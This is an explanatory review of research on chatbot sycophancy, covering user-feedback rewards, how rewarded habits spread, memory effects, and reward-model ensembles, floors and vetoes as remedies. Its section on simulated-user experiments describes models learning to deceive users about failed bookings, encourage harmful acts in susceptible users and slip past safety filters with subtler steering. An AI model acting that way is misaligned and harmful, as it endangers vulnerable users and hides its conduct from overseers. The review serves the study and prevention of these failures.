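Shi and colleagues found that sad or angry wording made models slightly less sycophantic and more honest on MASK, though it often reduced accuracy on medical reasoning. The finding that vulnerable users get worse answers may therefore depend on the model and the kind of question.

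### Personality set by instruction

Further evidence comes from models that played characters without being trained to. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models with 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. Each model also filled in a personality questionnaire as each persona. In nine of the models, personas that scored as more agreeable agreed with the user more often, and the correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87.

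Yet in all nine of those models, the average persona was less sycophantic than the model with no persona. Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy score was 0.36 with no persona and averaged 0.05 with one. Agreeableness and sycophancy are correlated in these models, but a developer can evidently give a model a personality without making it more sycophantic. The study used a keyword-based program that counted any agreement with an opinion as sycophantic, even if the opinion was reasonable.

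None of these three studies used clicks from real users. The nearest laboratory equivalent to Meta's heart reward is a preliminary experiment by Shi and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on a reward for empathy, with extra terms for length and quality. The model's empathy rose and its sycophancy increased slightly, while its factual recall and honesty fell. The experiment was a single run on one model, and a program rated the empathy.

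Meta could connect the two kinds of evidence by asking its baseline, moderate and aggressive versions the same factual questions, with and without a false belief from the user. The three versions differ only in the weight of the heart reward, so any steady increase in errors or agreement with the user from the first to the third would come from training on hearts. The test would not need new ratings or live users.

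### How a rewarded habit spreads

A warm manner meant for companionship or role-play may spread to other conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread in this way. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

The creatures came mainly from an optional personality called "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that signal tended to score answers with a goblin or gremlin higher than other answers to the same problem.

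OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to answers written without them. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in those answers as in answers written with the instructions. The absolute increase was smaller because goblins had been rarer there to begin with.

OpenAI also describes a second route through later supervised fine-tuning, which often reuses a model's own answers as examples. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the next model learned from them as examples of ordinary good writing, without any Nerdy instructions or reward. The company found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

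OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

This reward came from OpenAI's attempt to encourage a style, not from users' clicks, and the company published no experiment that retrained a model without it. The measurements are still good evidence that a trait rewarded in one small part of a product can spread to the rest. If warmth rewarded in companionship chats spread the same way, people asking about medicine or money would get some of that warmth too. OpenAI could trace the goblins because a text search finds every mention. Unwarranted agreement would be much harder to trace because the same words are often the correct response.

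## How a model learns which users reward agreement

A chatbot's answers depend on everything in the prompt, including what users reveal about themselves. Training can therefore make a chatbot more agreeable with some people and less agreeable with others, while barely changing how agreeable it is on average. A habit that appears only with certain users is harder to notice than one that appears in all kinds of conversations, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did.

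Suppose a model agrees with 10% of false claims, whoever makes them. Two per cent of users prefer the agreeing answer 69% of the time (a reward tilt of 0.8), and the rest prefer it 45% of the time (a tilt of −0.2). If the conversation shows which group a user belongs to, the odds rule applies to each group separately. At β = 5, agreement rises to 86% for the small group and falls to 4% for the others. The overall rate drops from 10% to 5.6%, so a developer who checked only the average would conclude that training reduced sycophancy. If the conversation didn't show which group a user belonged to, the model would learn from the groups' combined preference, and agreement would fall to about 4% for everyone.

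In theory, a small group of users is no better protected than a large one, because the policy that maximizes ratings does so for each prompt separately, regardless of how many other users there are. In practice, a small group provides fewer training examples, and only an experiment can show whether there are enough for the model to learn how that group rates responses.

### Training on simulated thumbs

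Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the model answered a fresh batch, and a second language model rated the answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

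The simulated users came from four settings. In the first version of the experiment, a chatbot could earn high ratings from all of them by behaving badly.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a wish to drink, gamble, steal or use violence | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | No mention that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | Claim success, question whether the trip was wise, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
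| Advice on a risky action | A user who went ahead, enjoyed it and rated later answers higher | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it from colleagues. The original model had behaved well in almost all conversations, although it behaved badly in some in the risky-action setting and readily agreed with users about politics. A different training method, which imitates only the best-rated answers, gave similar results more slowly.

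Williams and colleagues also trained three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased in all three. They tuned the training less carefully for Gemma, so they regard these increases as a lower bound. The Gemma results make it unlikely that the behaviour was a quirk of one small Llama model. However, they cover only the four settings in general and don't address the harder question of whether a model can single out a few users.

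The settings favoured bad behaviour in ways that real products might not. The booking tool failed every time, and the instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. The simulated users who took the risky action always had a good experience. The researchers accept that both features are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does.

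### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem probably don't want encouragement to gamble. So for the therapy setting, the researchers divided the simulated users into "gameable" ones, who rate harmful support highly, and others who prefer honest advice. In the overspending conversations, for example, the rating model scored replies as if gameable users wanted approval for the purchase and the others wanted the chatbot to talk them out of it.

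The model also saw notes on each user, as it might in a product with memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the rest properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable group shrank.

In one comparison, the researchers tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of the same patient, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The versions differed only in two character traits. The model urged the dependent one to take the drug and suggested exercise or meditation to the other.

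Asking the model to write out its reasoning first did not help. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and the researchers found only one case where the written reasoning led to safe advice. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches an answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate.

### How obvious the cues were

An obvious objection is that the word "gullible" in the notes gave the answer away. Williams and colleagues tried four versions with other cues, in each of which half of the users were gameable:

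- With no notes, but messages that made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With no notes and messages that gave little away, it struggled to distinguish users after one message but had no trouble after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to rely on the user's next reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
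- With notes that differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, it learned that fans of red were gameable, again faster than with the original notes.

The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible made the model more careful at first, which slowed the training. The colour result also shows that the cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. Any detail that correlates with how users rate can serve as the cue, including one that no reviewer would think to check.

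This only partly answers the objection, because none of these versions had both faint cues and rare users. Suppose a turn of phrase is four times as common among gameable users as among others. If half of all users are gameable, there is an 80% chance that a user who uses the phrase is gameable. If only 2% are, the chance is about 8%, and harmful encouragement would usually reach someone who rates it badly. A model would need stronger cues, or several faint ones together, to identify such a small group.

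### How the remedies fell short

The researchers first tried to keep the model safe by mixing in examples from two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, throughout training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples presumably taught the model to handle the kinds of request they contained, while the simulated users kept rewarding harmful replies in the therapy conversations.

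Filtering the conversations worked better. GPT-4o-mini read them and removed harmful ones before they could be used as good examples. The researchers tried a plain yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best, and combining the strict scale with the negative examples did not help further.

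In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided telling users the bad news about the error and was harder to recognise as deception. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but the filter still let many of these conversations through.

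The filter failed differently in therapy and politics. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and those left over were much milder than the model's usual output, but the model still learned harmful behavior from these borderline cases. A filter that judges each conversation against a fixed standard may miss a slight bias in the same direction across thousands of acceptable answers, and repeated training can then amplify that bias.

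### Why the usual tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for toxic language and gave them two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues, one with quiz questions and the other with requests for feedback on poems, arguments and solutions. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% of such users showed no difference from it.

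The harmful habits carried over to new situations. For example, a model trained to give advice on risky actions went on to misreport failed bookings. Memorisation of the training conversations alone therefore doesn't explain why the tests missed these habits. A quiz question contains neither a troubled user nor a cue to that user's type, so it doesn't trigger a habit that depends on them. Adding safety data made the tests more misleading, because it improved the scores but barely changed the behaviour in the therapy setting.

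Reading ordinary conversations is more promising, but rare users are easy to miss. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will typically include two of its members, but has a 13% chance of including none. An AI judge that read conversations like those used in training could spot the blatant harm in therapy and politics, but often missed the subtler steering. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations. A developer could also give the model the same message with different user descriptions and compare the answers, but would need some idea of which descriptions matter.

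### How far the simulation can be trusted

The experiment included no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of users rated answers this way, and that repeatedly giving such models to real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They also point to Wen and colleagues' study, in which models learned to mislead paid evaluators. That study supports the claim that models can learn to exploit real people's mistakes, but not the claim that they can learn which people to target, because the models had no information about individual evaluators.

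The simulation's most important assumption is that some users reliably reward harmful encouragement and reveal this in what they write. The experiment is good evidence of what training does when that is true, but it doesn't show how many people rate a real chatbot this way or how recognisable they are. Finding that out would require a developer's own records.

The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two turns.

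*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the politics and risky-action settings, with the same division into gameable and other users. Its researchers also rewrote users' messages to make liberals and socialists sound more entrenched in their views and conservatives and the alt-right less so. The main finding is that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is designed. This is a reason to be cautious about any single result from these settings, including the failure of the safety data. The follow-up also simulates its users' ratings, so it can't show how real people would rate the answers.

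### Adapting to a user without new training

A chatbot can also treat people differently without any training on their ratings. Many products place a stored profile or earlier conversations before the user's question, which changes the model's input and therefore its answer. In the therapy experiment, by contrast, training changed how the model responded to the same description.

To separate these effects, a developer can give the model the same user profiles before and after training on ratings. Any difference in its responses to different users before this training comes from how the original model responds to context, and any increase in that difference comes from the training. The studies of profiles and memory tested only finished models, so they measure how strongly those models respond to context but can't show whether training on user ratings caused it.

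Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages from 953 invented users, written to get the models to agree. They put different material before each message and used a grader to count only unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. The table shows how much the rate of such agreement changed, in percentage points, compared with the message alone.

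| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics, without a profile | −1.45 |

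A profile of somebody else had little effect on inappropriate agreement, so the increase doesn't come from adding just any personal profile. The long technical conversation slightly reduced it, so length alone doesn't explain the increase either. But a personal conversation raised it even when it came from a different invented user, which suggests that the models respond partly to a personal conversational style and not only to facts about the person asking.

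The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini at the high end. The average increase was nearly the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes messages.

A user's message can also prompt agreement without a profile. When given only the message, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time if it suggested that the user was closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% if the user seemed open to it. On this test, the models were therefore least likely to correct the users who most needed it. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these rates are much too high to use as estimates for everyday conversations.

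### What memory adds

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

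Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that a language model had written from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
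| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

Memory profiles had large effects on three models, which fits OpenAI's remark that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest the instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. They couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently.

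The increase in sycophancy doesn't seem to come from the models tailoring their agreement to each student. Unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations containing no details about the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Researchers measured how well two of the models understood the students' personalities, and better understanding wasn't associated with more agreement in the dilemmas. The students' gender and politics didn't make a significant difference either, although 38 people are too few to rule out modest effects.

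Political explanations gave a different result. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy, with and without the student's history, and had students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer the student's politics very accurately, its explanations came closer to the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. In those cases the models were adapting to the individual student, though a slanted explanation can still be true.

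A memory system can also cause sycophancy by recording a conversation badly. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, then asked the model a question on the same subject. They gave the model either the full conversation or the short notes that three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it, and measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

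On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, but 41.2% with notes from Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. On science and medicine, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the mistaken moral belief (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism, because the notes then included the user's change of mind.

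The same systems also helped when the user had been right. On moral questions the model had at first got wrong, notes recording the user's correct belief led it to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases. A model that follows its notes this closely becomes sycophantic or better informed depending on what the notes contain, without learning which users reward agreement.

Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's replies in the stored notes and by summarising the conversation as a whole. Better notes would help less with a model trained to exploit certain users, since the model in the therapy experiment could recognise such users from their messages alone.

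## Combining several reward models

Unlike filters and better memory notes, replacing the single reward model with several changes the reward itself. An answer that one model overrates may then get low scores from the others. This works well against mistakes that only one model makes, but much less well against a bias toward flattery that every model has learned from the same ratings. To correct that shared bias, a developer needs a reward with a different aim.

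### How an ensemble works

The members of a reward-model ensemble all estimate how well people would rate an answer, but they must differ in some way for the ensemble to be useful. The method that takes the least compute is to fine-tune the same language model several times with different random seeds, which change the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. A developer can also give each member a different random sample of the preference data. Starting from separately pre-trained language models takes the most compute. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate how uncertain a reward is, and the simplest ones vary only the seed.

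The developer then needs a rule for turning the members' scores into one reward. Three common ones are:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score any member gives
- the mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
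|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Flattering answer | 1.4, 1.5, 1.3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the bad one higher, because a single score of 3.0 outweighs two low scores. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the good one higher. But all three rules rank the flattering answer above the good one, because each model scores it exactly 0.4 higher, which adds no disagreement to penalise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.4 means that raters choose the flattering answer about 60% of the time, so all three models may have predicted the ratings correctly.

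Taking the minimum also requires the scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between rewards, so one model could score every answer much higher than the others do. Its score would then almost never be the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

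Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. With β again standing for optimisation pressure, its cautious version is

combined reward = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × score))

The combined reward is close to the mean score when β is near zero and close to the minimum when β is very large. For small β, it is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The formula implies that a developer who trains harder should give more weight to the lowest score. The bad answer's combined reward falls from 1.10 with β near zero to 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.22 at β = 5, while the good answer's stays close to 1. The flattering answer scores 0.4 higher than the good one at every value of β.

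### Where ensembles help

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the overoptimisation experiment of Gao and colleagues with publicly available models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The ensemble consisted of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, each trained on pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random in one version of the experiment.

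They first used the ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. As with Meta's helpfulness scores, these percentages mean little, and the shape of the curves is more informative. As the number of answers grew, quality did not decline with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually declined with the mean when the labels were noisy.

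In reinforcement learning, using the minimum score across the reward models or a variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. Ensembles of four and five models usually performed about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

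Training on the mean score apparently did worse because it led the chatbot towards answers that some of the reward models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the chatbot trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when training included a variance penalty.

We can learn little about flattery from these results. Labels reversed at random don't favour any kind of answer, but raters who like agreement bias the labels towards agreeable answers, and all five reward models would learn that bias. The large model used to judge quality had learned from human preferences, so if it scored flattering answers higher, flattery would have counted as quality. Coste and colleagues also left open whether ensembles help as much when a developer keeps retraining the reward models on fresh ratings, as a company that collects thumbs-ups might.

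### Separately pre-trained members

Eisenstein and his colleagues at Google used human preference labels to test whether the source of the differences between reward models matters. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and factually consistent summarisation.

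On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue. Two reward models with similar test accuracy may therefore produce different chatbots.

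The researchers compared single reward models with ensembles of five using best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model was used to compare the chosen answer with one from the original model. It preferred the chosen answer 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pre-training seed. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell least often with the best ensemble as training continued.

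Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the mean score usually worked best or nearly best and that taking the minimum worked worse overall, which seems to contradict the results with noisy labels. The two studies may differ because caution helps most when individual reward models make large mistakes. Even in their study, the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

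The larger reward model used as the evaluator had learned from the same data as the ensemble. The researchers found more reward hacking when they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. A developer who checks a chatbot with another reward model trained on the same ratings may therefore miss errors that both reward models share.

### Averaging the models themselves

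Five separate reward models take five times the memory and computation of one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, into a single reward model. It fine-tunes several models from the same pre-trained one, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints. Averaging works because this shared origin keeps the models similar enough, and it would not work for networks trained separately from scratch.

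The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries, with preference labels from a large PaLM model instead of people. They trained one summariser on the average of six reward models and another on the best single reward model. The labelling model preferred the first summariser's output 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual collapse in quality but didn't raise peak quality. The same kind of model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the test would have counted summaries that better matched that model's biases as an improvement.

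Averaging weights also handled mislabelled examples better than averaging scores. When the researchers swapped 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong ones and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. They explain this with a simplified network in which each fine-tuning run learns a given feature with probability p. The feature's influence is proportional to p when the developer averages scores, but to p² when the developer averages weights. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its full influence with averaged scores and 4% with averaged weights.

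A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence either way. If all runs learn that agreement earns good ratings, but only half learn to recognise a subtle factual error, averaging weights leaves the first feature's influence unchanged and cuts the second's from 50% to 25%. On this simplified account, the method could make a shared preference for agreement relatively stronger. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on length, the average probably will too. They mention sycophancy as a risk of reward hacking but don't test it.

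Weight averaging also can't be used with separately pre-trained members, which gave the best results in the Google study. Other ensembles that save compute involve a similar compromise. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three scoring layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate models. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members that differed only in their scoring layers did less to prevent reward hacking than members with small trainable additions throughout the network.

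### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that even their best ensembles failed to prevent. After training for helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest sequence they shared with the original post. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

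As with sycophancy, training turned raters' slight preferences for longer summaries and more copying into large changes in the summaries. The lists are harder to explain, because raters showed no clear preference for them. The researchers suggest that training moves a chatbot towards answers unlike those in the preference data, where all the reward models may make the same error, so their agreement is a poor sign that a score is reliable.

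The farewells in Meta's heart experiment would probably have appeared with an ensemble too, because every reward model trained on those hearts could have learned to associate them with farewells.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the problem. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

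Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth of σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 60% of σ², and a hundred models reduce it to 50.5%. At that correlation, the variance stays above half of σ², the level two models with uncorrelated errors would reach, however many models the developer adds.

They also derive an upper limit on how much quality best-of-N can lose by choosing with the ensemble instead of with perfect knowledge. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lower this limit by 23% compared with one model. Choosing from 64 answers instead of 4 raises it by 73%, so choosing from more answers can easily cancel the benefit of the ensemble.

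A developer also can't find a shared error by studying the scores. The flattering answer's scores of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3 could come from three accurate models if the answer deserved about 1.4, or from three models that each overrated it by about 1.0 if it deserved 0.4. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can tell such cases apart using internal scores alone. An outside judge can help, but its own mistakes look the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact fact-checking program and a judge from a different source.

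*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the ensemble's reward models or the human annotators disagree among themselves. This might help with an answer that some people love and others find insincere, but it would not help with flattery that nearly everyone likes.

The original experiments by Coste, Eisenstein, Ramé and their colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and none used ratings from a live chatbot's users. The newer work on ensembles mainly concerns uncertainty, shared errors and computing requirements. The case that ensembles won't remove flattery is therefore strong but indirect, because it rests on the mathematics and on similar failures with length, lists and copying.

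### Reward models with different aims

A developer can also combine reward models that measure different things, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and user approval. A false but flattering answer might score high for approval and low for accuracy. Both scores can be correct, so the developer has to decide which should count for more.

OpenAI and Meta both describe adding up weighted rewards. This is simple, but a high score on one aim can make up for a low score on another. The invented answers below respond to a user with a mistaken belief.

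| Answer | Helpfulness | Approval | Helpfulness + 0.3 × approval | Helpfulness + 0.5 × approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Warm correction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Flattering agreement | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.02 | 1.50 |

The warm correction wins when approval has a weight of 0.3, and flattery wins at 0.5. Even at 0.3, flattery would win if training found a version with an approval score above 2.8. A weight that gives good results early in training may therefore stop working later.

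Changing a weight can also have unexpected effects. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that write formal descriptions of processes. Giving correct syntax 60% of the reward produced a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward function. The model's outputs had collapsed into a narrow, mostly invalid range. Changing the weights partly steered a Qwen model but did not steer a Llama model at all. The task is far from conversation, but the result suggests that giving accuracy more weight may not make a chatbot more accurate.

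### Setting a floor

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a limit. For example, training could raise user approval only while average helpfulness stays at or above a floor θ. The usual method adjusts the policy to increase

approval + μ × (helpfulness − θ)

while also adjusting μ, which can't be negative. If helpfulness drops below the floor, μ rises and helpfulness counts for more. If helpfulness is above the floor, μ falls towards zero. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weight changes as training proceeds. The developer decides how much helpfulness the chatbot must keep, which is easier to judge than whether approval should count for 0.3 or 0.5.

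Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, compared setting limits on rewards with giving them fixed weights. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday dialogues. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They then tested the model with other automatic measures of language quality and variety. As training raised either reward, the score on this final test improved at first and then fell.

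The researchers estimated the reward levels at which the test score peaked and used them as limits. Two versions kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward either to reach at least its level (a floor) or to match it (an exact target). Both did better than fixed weights, and the exact target did slightly better than the floor by the end, perhaps because one reward kept rising above its floor. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each reward, did worse than the other two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

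The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers used ten trial runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the limits. Setting the exact targets 10% higher or lower reduced the final score. The best level for each reward also changed when the researchers considered both rewards together, so a developer can't safely set each limit separately. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the version with exact targets held up better than the one with fixed weights.

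The experiment supports capping user approval or setting a target for it, since approval may be a useful guide only up to a point. But Moskovitz and colleagues needed a trusted measure of quality to find that point, and their study used two automatic rewards and no human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model. The hard part for a chatbot would be finding a measure of quality that doesn't reward flattery. If the helpfulness model also rewards agreement, a chatbot can become more sycophantic without its helpfulness score dropping below the floor.

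An average can also hide harm to a few people. If helpfulness is 1.0 in 98% of conversations and zero in the other 2%, the average is 0.98, which is above a minimum of 0.95. A chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful behaviour only in susceptible users, could meet such a minimum.

### Giving a separate judge a veto

A stricter design keeps the scores separate and applies the limit to every answer. A developer using best-of-N could discard all answers with a helpfulness score below 0.8, then choose the remaining answer with the highest approval score. Of the three answers in the last table, this selects the warm correction, however high the flattering answer's approval score is. User ratings then influence how the chatbot says something, but they can't get an answer selected if its helpfulness score is below the limit.

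The judge has to be right about individual answers, which is harder than being right on average. If it wrongly rejects unusual but good answers, the chatbot may become bland or evasive. Repeated training can also teach the chatbot to exploit whatever the judge misses, as happened with the filters in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

Making the factual judge a separate model matters less than keeping it independent of user ratings. A judge trained on thumbs-ups would repeat users' mistakes, while one that checks claims against reliable sources could catch some of them. If the chatbot can take actions, the judge also needs a record of what the chatbot did, because the chatbot's own account may be false.

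### Which distortions each design can catch

The table assumes that the ensemble's members learned from the same ratings, and that the floor or veto uses an independent measure.

| Distortion | Ensemble | Floor on an average | Veto on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model overrates an odd answer | Usually | If it lowers average quality enough | If the judge recognises the fault |
| A habit that happens to go with good ratings, such as saying goodbye | Rarely | If someone thought to measure it | If someone thought to check for it |
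| Raters prefer agreement with false claims | No | If the measure checks facts | If the judge checks facts |
| The chatbot flatters or misleads only a few users | No | Usually not | If the judge recognises those cases |
| Raters can't see the error | No | If the measure uses evidence they lacked | If the judge has evidence they lacked |

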